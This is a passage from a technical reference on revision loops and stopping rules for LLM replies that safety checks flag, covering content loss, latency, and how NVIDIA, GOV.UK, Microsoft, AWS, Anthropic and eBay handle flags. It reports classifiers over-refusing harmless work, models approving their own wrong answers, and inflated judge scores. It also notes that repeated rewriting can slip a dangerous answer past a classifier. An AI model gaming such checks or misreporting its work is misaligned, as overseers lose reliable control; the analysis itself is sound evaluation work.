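The three best models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. Short tests predicted the results of long ones poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after twenty. The loss slowed as editing continued. GPT-5.4 finished at 71.5, but would have finished at about 56 if it had kept losing content at its initial rate.

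These figures can't be used as estimates for a loop that repairs flagged sentences. Each edit reorganised a whole document of several thousand words or symbols, with unrelated files in the model's context, and few replies go through 20 passes. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models preserved essentially everything. The experiment still suggests a risk for long documents, because a reviser that reproduces the whole text to change one part has many chances to alter the rest.

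Laban and colleagues found that general measures of similarity, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, accounted for at most 25% of the variation in the study's detailed scores. Asking a judge whether a rewrite means the same thing as its original is therefore likely to miss small but serious changes. Extracting the facts from both versions and comparing them is safer, although somebody has to decide in advance which facts matter.

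The other natural defence is to confine the edit to the flagged part. Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, but the models still tended to write out whole files, which is partly why they finished about 6 points lower on average than without the tools. A revision loop can enforce the limit by sending the reviser one flagged sentence and having ordinary software put the replacement back into the untouched draft. None of these experiments tests that arrangement on its own. It should prevent unintended changes elsewhere in the reply, but it also prevents the reviser from correcting a second sentence that repeats the same mistake, so the checks still need to run on the whole text afterwards.

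## What each extra pass costs, and rules for stopping

Every pass takes time and money, besides the damage it can do to a text. Buffering delays every user, and revision adds a much longer delay for users whose drafts the check flags.

### A worked example

Suppose a model takes 6 seconds to write a draft and the check takes 0.5 seconds. With streaming, users would start reading almost at once. With buffering, they all wait at least 6.5 seconds to see anything. Each revision pass adds another 6.5 seconds, for a rewrite and a new check. Suppose also that the check flags 10% of first drafts and 40% of rewrites, and that the system allows three passes. These inputs are assumptions, and the results are this reference's own arithmetic:

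| Passes used | Share of requests | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 6.5 seconds |
| 1 | 6% | 13 seconds |
| 2 | 2.4% | 19.5 seconds |
| 3 | 1.6% | 26 seconds |

The mean wait is

6.5 + 6.5 × (0.10 + 0.04 + 0.016) ≈ 7.5 seconds.

Revision adds a second to the mean wait, so a developer who tracks the average would hardly notice that about one user in 60 waits 26 seconds. The check flags 40% of those final rewrites too, so 0.64% of all users wait 26 seconds and then receive a refusal or another fallback. Capping revision at one pass would cut the longest wait to 13 seconds and the mean to about 7.2, but 4% of requests would end in a fallback.

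The share of rewrites that the check flags probably rises above the assumed 40% on later passes. In Arimbur's coding experiment, each repair fixed a smaller share of the remaining failures than the one before. If the check flagged 60% of second rewrites, the share of users waiting 26 seconds would rise from 1.6% to 2.4%, but the mean wait would rise by only 0.05 seconds.

False alarms also delay replies. In the earlier example with 40 faulty drafts per 1,000, more than half of the flagged drafts were sound, so most of the people waiting for a rewrite wouldn't need one.

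### Measured costs of checking

A check can take much longer than half a second. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) reports the delay from having a second model call review each finished draft. The median time per request rose from 46.8 to 69.4 seconds, or 48%, and the 95th percentile from 116.5 to 154.5 seconds. None of the test requests contained the kind of conflict the review was meant to catch, so this is the delay for users who didn't need the review. A monitor that read the input while the main model was writing added only 17% to the median, but it can't catch a fault that first appears in the output.

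Small guard models are far quicker. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds per call and a 90th percentile of about 60, excluding network delays. The guard is fast partly because it produces a single token, which is enough for a verdict but not for feedback. A system could run a guard like this on every draft and call a slower judge to write feedback only on the flagged ones. In the worked example, 10% of first drafts would then need the slower call. However, if the guard failed to flag a faulty draft, the slower judge would never check it.

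Monitoring during generation adds a small delay to every token. *ADTGuard* (2026) reports about 2.3 milliseconds per token, which increased the time to generate a 1,024-token reply from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds (12.4%). A half-second check at the end would add less total time, but the user would wait about 20 seconds to see any of a reply this long if it were held until the check finished. With monitoring during generation, the first token was ready after 0.13 seconds.

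### What different stopping rules require

| Stop when | Information needed | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of passes is over | None about the draft | Keeps rewriting sound drafts if the check keeps flagging them |
| The check accepts the draft | A verdict on each draft | Delivers faults that the check misses |
| The text stops changing | The last few drafts | Mistakes a stuck draft for a finished one |
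| The model seems confident | Token probabilities and labelled past attempts | Accepts confident mistakes |
| The expected gain is worth less than the next pass | A reliable score, the cost of a pass, the value of quality and records of past runs | Treats an inflated score as real quality |
| The draft is sound enough that revision would do more harm than good | Error rates for the check, and fix and break rates for the reviser | Makes wrong decisions if the estimated rates are wrong |

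A system can combine these rules, and almost any loop needs a fixed cap in case the other rules never stop it.

### Fixed caps and diminishing returns

The right limit on attempts depends on how quickly further attempts stop helping. *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (Dixit, 2026) measured this for an agent that carries out visual tasks, such as blurring the smallest object in a picture. One instance of Google's Gemini model planned the steps, image software executed them, and a second instance compared the result with the instruction. If the second instance judged the attempt a failure, the planner received the reason and tried again, up to five attempts in all. Over ten tasks with 200 images each, the share judged successful was about 62% after one attempt, 70% after two, 75% after three and 79% after five.

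The number of attempts needed for each extra success rises faster than it appears to from the curve. Of every 100 tasks, 38 needed a second attempt and 8 of those succeeded, or about one success for every 5 attempts. Third attempts produced one success for every 6, and fourth and fifth attempts together produced about one for every 12.

Some of those late successes may not be real. The curve counts a task as solved once any attempt passes, so it can't fall, and Dixit gives no error rate for the verifying model. If that model wrongly accepted 8% of failed attempts, those errors alone would produce the rise from 75% to 79%. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It reports that later attempts corrected 25 to 33% of initial failures, but a rise from 62% to 79% means that 17 of every 38 failures, or about 45%, eventually passed. The results are therefore better evidence of diminishing returns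 than of exact success rates.

A stopping rule that adapts to each request can take longer than a fixed number of rounds. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) describes a statistical rule for ending a debate between models, with a limit of eight rounds. On school maths problems, the rule cut the median time to 12.1 seconds, from 42.2 with a fixed-round method. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, 99.5% of the debates ran to the limit, and the time rose from 52.5 to 116.1 seconds. In an earlier simulation, 1% or less had reached the limit. A developer should therefore measure an adaptive rule on real requests, including the slowest ones, before relying on it to save time.

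### Weighing the next gain against its cost

A cap on the number of passes does not depend on how good the current draft is. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, use the draft's score to decide whether another pass is worthwhile. Their approach comes from optimal stopping theory, which also covers problems such as when to sell an asset.

After k passes, the draft has a score x between 0 and 1. Stopping earns βx, where β is the value of a perfect score. Another pass costs c and produces a new score, x′. If V(k, x) is the most that the system can expect to earn from this point, then

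V(k, x) = max{βx, −c + E[V(k+1, x′)]}.

The first term is the value of stopping now. The second is the expected value of continuing and then making the best decision at every later step. The equation is a Bellman equation, meaning that it defines the value of a decision in terms of the value of later ones. The system must stop at the last permitted pass, so V there is βx, and the earlier values can be calculated backwards from that point.

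The solution is simple if the score never falls, a better draft never leads to a worse next score, and the expected gain shrinks as the score rises. The best policy is then to stop once the score reaches a certain threshold, which is the same after every pass. Below the threshold, the expected gain from one more pass is worth more than its cost:

β × E[x′ − x] > c.

Suppose each 0.1 of score is worth 1 cent and a pass costs half a cent. Another pass is then worthwhile only if the expected gain in score exceeds 0.05. If a draft scores 0.6 and another pass has a 30% chance of raising this to 0.8 and otherwise changes nothing, the expected gain is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the system should continue. Once the draft scores 0.8, if another pass has only a 20% chance of raising it to 0.9 and otherwise changes nothing, the expected gain is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the system should stop.

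The example assumes that the system can go back to the earlier draft if the rewrite is worse. Suppose instead that it must deliver the latest version, and that the first of these passes also has a 20% chance of lowering the score from 0.6 to 0.3. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, which cancels the expected gain, so the pass is no longer worth running.

### The test on coding tasks

Hammar and colleagues fitted the model to 50 programming tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.1 Codex Mini. A program scored 0 if it failed its tests, and otherwise scored higher the less time and memory it used. Most of the improvement over ten iterations came in the first three or four, while the cost grew roughly in proportion to the number of iterations. An iteration cost between a quarter of a cent and one cent on average.

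They then tested the threshold rule on 50 other tasks, comparing it with fixed numbers of iterations from one to six and with an earlier adaptive rule that learns by trial which of eleven thresholds works best. The threshold rule gave the most value after subtracting costs for all three models and all four values of β. No fixed number was best in every case, because more iterations were worthwhile when quality was valued more highly. The paper plots these results but doesn't list the numbers, so it is hard to say how large the advantage was.

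The comparison also makes the threshold rule look somewhat better than it should. At one of the tested values of β, a perfect program is worth one cent, which is also what Haiku's average iteration costs. No iteration can earn back its cost at that value, but every fixed rule in the comparison requires at least one. The fixed rules also couldn't stop early when a program was already good, whereas most production loops have a cap but also stop as soon as the draft passes.

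The experiment also could not show damage from revision, because the system measured each program by running it and kept the best one so far. A bad rewrite cost money but never lowered the score. A bank that scores its replies with a language-model judge has no such objective measure. If revision inflates the judge's score, as in the essay experiment described earlier, the threshold rule will stop at a draft that is not good enough.

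The rule also doesn't take into account how the draft reached its score. A program that still scores 0 after nine iterations gets another, just as a program that has failed once does, even though repeated failure suggests a harder task. The rule therefore gives the most passes to the drafts that are probably least likely to improve, and a system using it would still need a cap or a point at which it starts over.

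### Keeping the best version so far

With any stopping rule, the system can save every draft and deliver the one with the best score. Thought-ICS benefited from a narrower version of this, which restored the first answer when the model accepted no later one. Choosing the best-scoring draft prevents the kinds of damage that the score detects, but it also favours drafts whose scores are too high by chance, as in the translation tests described earlier.

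Suppose each rewrite is 1 point worse than the current draft on a ten-point scale, and the measured difference has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. A rewrite will then score higher than the draft about 16% of the time, by an average of about half a point. A log of accepted rewrites would show only improvements, although every one of them made the text worse.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect in loops that rewrite a model's instructions. In each round, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its task instruction, and the loop kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a small set of questions. When the set had 16 questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on 600 other questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first rewrite,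 only 4 to 39% of new versions were better than the current one, depending on the setting.

Over whole runs, stricter rules for accepting a change did no better than keeping the highest-scoring version. Testing the first and final versions on 64 questions held out from the loop removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

An instruction can affect thousands of requests, so it may be worth testing on hundreds of questions. A judge will probably read a reply to one bank customer only once or twice, so luck can affect the reply's score much more. That strengthens the case for a separate final judge. The system should also exclude any draft that reveals an account number, however well it scores.

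### When the text settles or the model approves it

Wu and colleagues suggest stopping once both the edit distance and the length of the text have become stable. This rule needs no check, so it is convenient for polishing prose. But a loop for flagged drafts ends as soon as the draft passes, so a draft that stops changing while still in the loop is still flagged. At that point it makes sense to start afresh or use the fallback, since another pass will probably take 6.5 seconds and return the same words.

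Letting the model decide when to stop is not much safer. In *RefineBench* (2025), most models stopped refining after three or four turns on average, although the best score after five turns was still below 32%.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping for Large Language Models*, measured how often such approval was wrong. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 500 reasoning questions and then reviewed its answers. It approved 84% of them, but nearly one in five of those approved answers (16% of all answers) was wrong. It proposed changes to only about 38% of its wrong answers.

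Stopping on approval still worked better than always continuing to a third generation, which lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 71.2%. With the approval rule, accuracy was 74.0% after an average of 2.15 generations. But the rule mostly avoided harm the loop would have caused, and delivering the first answer would have been almost as accurate with less than half the generations. The method did raise accuracy on a set of competition maths problems from 26.2% to 40.4%, but the starting score is surprisingly low for this model, so some of the gain may come from fixing the format of answers.

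Yu, Liu and colleagues also asked the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Every threshold from 60% to 90% stopped the loop after the first answer to all 100 test questions, because the model's stated confidence was never below 90%.

### Stopping on token confidence

The probabilities a model assigns to its tokens may be more informative than the confidence it states in words. A model that gives nearly all the probability to one next token is more certain than one that spreads it over several. *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement* (Jin, Tanno and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called CoRefine that uses this signal. It divides each solution into 16 parts and averages the confidence in each. A small neural network then decides whether to stop, re-examine the solution or try a different approach. The loop allows up to 20 iterations but used about 2.7 on average. If the network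 never stops the loop, the system returns the latest answer, even if an earlier one was better.

CoRefine scored higher than single attempts on competition maths problems. On one contest, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 58.0% with one attempt, 72.6% with a majority vote over 20 attempts and 81.3% with CoRefine. On another, the majority vote scored higher than CoRefine, 91.3% to 86.7%.

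CoRefine always used fewer tokens than the 20-attempt vote, but it wasn't always faster. With the larger Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME contest, it used 95% fewer tokens but took 38% longer. Separate attempts can run at the same time, whereas each revision must wait for the previous one. A developer comparing revision with fresh attempts should therefore measure both computing cost and running time.

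According to the paper's abstract, the network is right 92.6% of the time when it confidently stops. That figure is for a variant that explores several solutions at once, and it covers only the 94 of 120 problems on which at least half of the decisions were to stop. When the researchers tested the basic network on separate DeepSeek solutions, 84.6% of those it accepted were correct. The researchers also appear to have taken training examples from some of the 120 problems, so 92.6% may be too high even for the variant.

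Confidence failed as a guide in several ways. It was slightly higher for wrong solutions than for right ones at first, and became lower only later. Average confidence also dropped sharply between iterations, and one version of the network, trained on a mixture of early and late attempts, always stopped after the first attempt because it treated the normal high confidence of that attempt as a signal to stop. On biology questions with an "insufficient information" option, models were more confident when they declined to answer than when they answered correctly, so a simple confidence threshold favoured unnecessary refusals.

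This rule doesn't use a check, so an unreliable one can't directly affect its results. But the rule needs token probabilities, which a company renting a model may not receive, and thousands of past attempts labelled as right or wrong. It would also work poorly for many policy violations, since a model can assign very high probability to an account number that it should not reveal.

### Allowing for an unreliable check

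Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, include the check's error rates in the decision. Their method, VRR-Stop, uses the verdicts so far to estimate the probability b that the current draft is sound. If the reviser has fix rate F and break rate B, one more pass changes the chance of a sound draft by

(1 − b)F − bB.

This is positive only while b is below F/(F + B), the same limit that appears in the fix-and-break recursion. A flag alone therefore doesn't always justify a revision.

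The earlier example of 1,000 drafts shows why. The check flags 36 faulty drafts and 48 sound ones, so a flagged draft has a 57% chance (48/84) of being sound. If the reviser fixes 40% of the faulty drafts it receives and breaks 30% of the sound ones, the limit is also 57% (0.4/0.7). Revising all 84 drafts would fix about 14 and break about 14, for no net gain.

Running the check a second time could help. If the errors in the two runs were independent, the second run would flag about 32 of the 36 faulty drafts again but only 2 of the 48 sound ones. Revising just those drafts would fix about 13 and break fewer than one. At half a second each, the second readings would take 42 seconds and would avoid 49 rewrites that take more than 300 seconds. The system would then deliver the other flagged drafts unrevised, about 4 of them faulty. That might be acceptable if the check looks for awkward wording,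 but not if it looks for private data.

A model's errors are unlikely to be fully independent from one reading to the next. In the Thought-ICS experiments, a majority vote of nine judgements by the same model was hardly more accurate than a single judgement. If the second reading mostly repeats the first, treating them as independent will make the system overconfident that a flag is right. A different kind of check would probably add more information than another reading by the same model.

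In a deliberately difficult test on school maths problems, VRR-Stop averaged 0.72 rounds of repair, and its final accuracy was 60.6 percentage points higher than that of five compulsory rounds. The gap probably reflects the harm done by the compulsory rounds more than the precision of the rule, because the researchers measured break rates that came close to 94%, and almost any rule that stops early would do well against repair that destructive.

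VRR-Stop needs labelled examples of drafts before and after repair, at most 300 in these experiments, to estimate the fix and break rates. The estimates only need to be accurate enough to put the draft on the correct side of the limit. They become unreliable when the check flags sound and faulty drafts at nearly the same rate. Wu, Shen and colleagues propose a fallback for then, which keeps the current draft unless the check's verdicts clearly favour a new version. This limits the damage from further rewriting, but with such a weak check, the current draft may also be faulty.

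## What deployed systems do with flagged outputs

VRR-Stop and similar rules depend on measured error rates for the check and the reviser. The companies and public bodies that check live replies are best placed to measure those rates, but they mostly publish documentation. This documentation describes what a product can do after a flag, and sometimes what its maker recommends, but not how often a rewrite helps. NVIDIA, the UK government and Anthropic document ways to stop or replace a flagged reply. Amazon documents a full revision loop, but customers have to run it themselves.

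### Errors and modified text

By default, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails software holds back the whole response until the checks finish. In streaming mode, it checks the text in chunks, each with about 50 earlier tokens so that it can catch a fault that spans two chunks. NVIDIA suggests 200 to 256 tokens per chunk for checks that need context, such as detecting invented facts, and 128 for a shorter delay.

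A system could release each chunk only after checking it, but NVIDIA's example turns on a setting that sends every token to the user immediately and collects the same tokens for checking. With 200-token chunks, the user could read roughly 150 words before the check starts. If a check flags a chunk, the software puts an error message into the stream, and the application has to deal with whatever the user has already seen. With this setting on, checking in chunks can't keep partial outputs from exposing unsafe content, contrary to NVIDIA's claim.

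OpenAI's guardrails software has the same weakness when it streams replies. For such cases, tianpan.co suggests removing the offending passage and showing the user that it was removed, instead of just cutting the reply off. The notice at least warns anyone who has already read the passage not to rely on it.

Guardrails AI's software lets a developer ask the model again, as described earlier, though not while streaming. According to Slack's documentation, Slack "may modify or block" a request or reply that fails a safety check, and the user usually receives a generated message that steers them elsewhere. For example, someone who asks who their least productive coworker is learns that Slackbot can't answer and may get a suggestion for a different question. Slack doesn't specify whether "modify" means deleting, masking or rewriting, so the statement is not evidence of a revision loop.

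Slack also lets workspace administrators choose among three levels of content filtering, partly so that the filters don't block legitimate questions about company policy. Loosening the filter reduces false alarms without revising the draft, but presumably misses more faults too.

### GOV.UK Chat refuses flagged answers

The UK government has published an unusually detailed record of how its chatbot for official guidance handles flagged answers. According to the Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024), testers had provoked problematic answers that the developers didn't think better prompts could prevent. The developers considered a separate model call for each rule, a single call covering all the rules, and a model trained for the purpose. Because the deadline for a live pilot was close, they originally chose a single call to GPT-4o, which had been accurate in their tests and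 was cheaper and faster than separate calls. If it flagged an answer, the user would see one general message saying that the answer had triggered a guardrail.

The record does not list revision as an option. The developers postponed assessing the false-positive rate. Because the pilot was closed to the public, they accepted that the check would miss some faults.

The service has since changed models but kept this basic design. According to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*, a record from October 2025, the service used Claude Sonnet 4 in a four-week test with up to 2,000 users. A further model call checked each answer for tone, quality and unwanted advice, and only answers that passed reached the user. According to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, last updated in April 2026, this check reports either that the answer broke no rules or the numbers of the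 rules it broke, such as 3 and 4. The rules cover areas including personal data, illegal activity and political rhetoric.

The documents describe no step for rewriting flagged answers. A reviser could use a list of broken rules, but it would still have to find the offending sentences. Developers can rerun the check in a separate testing tool and ask the model to explain its verdict, which helps them debug the check but doesn't change the flagged answer.

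In May 2026, the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) announced wider access to the chatbot, starting with all users of the GOV.UK app. Much of the work it describes aims to improve first drafts by selecting source pages more carefully and writing clearer instructions. If the guidance doesn't fully answer a question, the chatbot gives a partial answer. A refusal does less harm here than in many services, because people can still search the published guidance.

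The 2024 record called for particular attention to false positives. Two of the three later documents describe extensive testing, but none gives a false-positive rate or the share of answers the check blocks.

### Microsoft returns one corrected version

Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a service that compares a reply with source documents and flags statements that the sources don't support. An optional feature corrects these statements and returns the new text in the same response. If a patient's name is Jane in the source but Kevin in the summary, the feature returns the sentence with the right name.

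Microsoft introduced this feature as a preview in September 2024 in the blog post *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024), and the documentation still labels it a preview. Microsoft's overview describes a single correction, with no recheck and no setting for the number of passes. A developer who wanted repeated correction could send the corrected text through the service again.

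One of Microsoft's examples shows why repeating the same check may not be enough. A user asks for the current interest rate, the draft gives 5%, and the source gives 4.5% as of July 2024. The corrected reply is "The interest rate is 4.5%." This matches the source's figure but omits the date, so a customer who asked in 2026 would receive an old rate as if it were current. A check that compares only the figure with the source would miss this error.

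### Amazon documents a loop for customers to run

Amazon's automated reasoning checks test a reply against a company's policy, which the company must first express as logical rules. According to AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, language models translate the conversation into premises, such as how long an employee has worked at a company, and claims, such as that she qualifies for parental leave. The software then checks whether the rules support the claims. Its main findings are that a reply is valid, contradicts the rules, or is true only under some conditions. It can also report that the premises conflict or that the text has several possible meanings.

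The bank's incomplete reply, "Your account has a monthly fee of £5", would presumably fall into the conditional group. For these replies, the check returns one situation in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. Here, the false case would be a month when the customer pays in £1,500 or more, which would give the reviser the missing condition.

The checks only report findings. The customer's application has to send the draft, the findings and the relevant rules to a model, ask for a rewrite and submit the new version for checking. AWS recommends a hard limit, typically of two to five iterations, but cites no measurements for that range. At the limit, the application can return the best version with a warning or send a fallback message. AWS doesn't explain how to choose the best version when all have failed. For a reply that still contradicts the policy, its table of recommended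 actions lists only blocking and a fallback, which seems safer than a general warning that leaves the user to guess which sentence is wrong.

The application can also ask the user for missing information. The bank's assistant could ask how much the customer pays in each month, then give her a definite answer. In AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks rewriting chatbot reference implementation*, the model handling a conditional or ambiguous reply chooses whether to rewrite it or ask the user up to five questions. The loop pauses until the user responds or a time limit runs out. The user's answer gives the reviser new facts that another round of self-checking can't provide.

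The sample chatbot deals with only the most serious finding in each pass, so a reply with three faults may need three passes. AWS tries to limit this by giving the reviser the full policy every time.

AWS describes a reply marked valid as mathematically proven correct, given the premises and the rules. The proof covers only the claims that the software could translate, and the software lists the others as unverified. A wrong translation could produce a sound proof of something the reply doesn't say. The models that approved wrong answers in Ishay and Lee's experiments with a logic solver had a similar problem. AWS's software flags a reply as ambiguous if its translation models disagree, but this check won't catch a mistake that they all make.

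A configuration error can switch the checks off without warning. With two of AWS's three interfaces, the checks run only if the developer has tagged the relevant text. If the tags are missing, the request still succeeds and the reply goes unchecked. A loop that treats no findings as a pass would then deliver every draft. AWS tells developers to confirm that a usage counter in the response is above zero.

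### Anthropic stops the reply or changes models

Anthropic runs safety classifiers on its recent Claude models, mainly to prevent serious misuse in areas such as hacking and biology. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier can stop a reply before it begins or partway through. The developer receives a refusal code, usually with the category of the violation, and should discard any partial text.

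A developer can also have another model retry the request. The developer either accepts the model that Anthropic recommends for that category or names up to three models, which the system tries in order. Each model receives the same request, without an explanation of what was wrong with the first reply, and writes a new reply rather than revising the first.

The replacement model is often less capable by design. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that flagged biology requests go from Fable 5 to Opus 5 because Opus 5 could give less help to someone planning an attack. The flag reflects how much help a particular model could give, so having the same model reword its answer wouldn't solve the problem. Repeated rewriting would also give a dangerous answer more chances to get past the classifier, as repeated retries did in the earlier calculation.

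If the reply is streaming, the second model continues from the partial text, and the user keeps what has already arrived. Otherwise, the system omits the partial text and the second model starts over. Anthropic doesn't compare the results of the two methods. Continuing avoids an abrupt change on the screen, but the partial text may steer the second model in the direction that caused the flag. Starting over avoids that influence but loses any sound material.

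By default, a flag in Anthropic's own apps switches the conversation to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* states that the user sees a notice and that the conversation stays on that model until the user changes it back. If the user has turned switching off, a flag pauses the conversation so that they can edit the message or choose another model. The apps block outright any attempt to extract the model's private reasoning. The classifiers also read files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a flag, and the user may have trouble working out what to edit.

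### Changing what happens to later requests

A flag can also affect later requests. Once a conversation has switched models, Anthropic's system for developers sends further requests in that conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. This avoids paying for another attempt that the classifier would probably stop, but one false alarm can leave a user with a weaker model for many turns.

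*Hierarchical Online Prompt Mutation with Dual-Loop Feedback for Guardrailed Evidence Document Generation* (Agaram Sundar and Morabia, 2026) describes a more ambitious system at the online marketplace eBay. A language model turns messages, receipts and scanned documents into a summary of the evidence in a dispute between a buyer and a seller. Checks written in code look for faults such as a misleading title, an unsupported claim or a mix-up between the buyer and the seller.

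When a document fails, the system links the failure to one of nine kinds of instruction in the prompt. It then changes that instruction, tests the new prompt against fixed rules and makes it available for later cases. A selection method called a bandit tries different prompts and gradually makes more use of those that receive better feedback from human reviewers and an automated judge. Flagged documents may go to a human reviewer, but the described procedure never sends them back to the model for a rewrite.

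Agaram Sundar and Morabia evaluated seven versions of the system on the same 600 disputes. These are five of them:

| Version | Disputes won | Disputed money won | Average rating (1 to 5) | Positive feedback | Passed the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 34.7% | 22.3% | 3.18 | 32.3% | 68.7% |
| Prompt changes and human feedback, no bandit | 40.5% | 33.2% | 3.68 | 64.8% | 79.7% |
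| Prompt changes, bandit, automated judge | 41.3% | 34.7% | 3.82 | 73.2% | 76.5% |
| Prompt changes, bandit, human feedback | 42.2% | 35.9% | 3.97 | 81.0% | 79.0% |
| Full system | 45.7% | 41.4% | 4.40 | 96.7% | 78.8% |

The full system won 66 more disputes than the fixed prompt, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But it passed the checks no more often than the version without the bandit, so passing more checks can't explain why it won more disputes than that version. About one in five of the full system's documents still failed a check, so a company that adapts its prompts will still need a way to handle flagged drafts.

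Positive feedback tripled, while the share of disputes won rose by about a third. Feedback from human reviewers and the judge shaped the prompts, so part of the rise in positive feedback may reflect prompts that suited their preferences. Wins may also have risen less because a good document often can't win a weak case.

The study uses the fixed prompt as a control, but Agaram Sundar and Morabia acknowledge that it did not randomly assign live disputes to different versions. A larger problem is that they report seven outcomes for each of the same 600 disputes, when a dispute normally has one. They describe these outcomes as observed, not simulated, but don't explain how they obtained them. They also describe no separate set of cases for developing the prompts, which matters because the loops in Hu and Tang's experiments looked much better on the questions that had guided them. The win rates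 are weak evidence until these points are clear. Agaram Sundar and Morabia both work for eBay, and nearly all the documents in a related review concerned goods that didn't match their description, so the results may not extend to fraud or missing deliveries.

The developers of GOV.UK Chat also study failures so they can improve later answers, but they avoid changes aimed at particular questions. The Government Digital Service argues that each improvement has to work across hundreds of thousands of pages. eBay's system makes narrower changes, which suits a task where the same few faults recur.

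### What operators would need to publish

Five figures would show whether revision helps a live system:

| Figure | How an operator could measure it | Nearest published information |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Count flagged drafts separately for each check | eBay's documents failed a check in 21.2% of cases with the full system |
| Passes per request | Record every rewrite and how each loop ended | AWS's sample chatbot records this, but AWS gives no totals |
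| False alarms | Have people judge a random sample of flagged drafts | Anthropic reports a relative reduction in biology fallbacks |
| Faults introduced | Compare drafts with their rewrites | No rate in any of the documentation above |
| Faults delivered | Have people judge a random sample of delivered replies, including those never flagged | No rate in any of the documentation above |

In Anthropic's testing, an update to Fable 5's biology classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. This relative change isn't enough to establish how often fallbacks still occur, and Anthropic gives no rate before or after the update. Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so perhaps one in seven still triggered a fallback after the update. Some of those fallbacks were for requests Anthropic does want to block.

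Anthropic evidently has more detailed measurements. It charges for refusals that arrive before any output in three categories, including biology, because it measures few false positives in them. It doesn't charge for such refusals in the hacking and general harms categories. Developers can infer from this which classifiers make fewer mistakes, but not how many. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* adds that a new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

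Even the flag rate needs a careful definition. According to Anthropic, a classifier's refusal has its own code, but a refusal written by the model arrives as ordinary text, so an operator who counts only the codes would undercount refusals. Operators should also publish the whole distribution of passes per request, because an average can hide the longest waits, as the latency example showed. The RAIL Guard paper reports flag and success rates, but they come from an experiment on collected replies, not from live use.

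Delivered faults are probably the hardest to measure. In the earlier example, the check flagged 84 of 1,000 drafts and missed 4 faulty ones among the other 916. If people read 500 randomly chosen unflagged replies from such a system, they would find about two faults on average, with an 11% chance of finding none. A reliable estimate would require reading several thousand replies.

Revisions take much less work to audit because there are fewer of them. In the same example, people would need to compare only 84 drafts with their rewrites for every 1,000 requests. If they first marked each draft as sound or faulty, without seeing the rewrite, they could calculate what share of the flagged drafts were false alarms and how often the reviser repaired or damaged them.
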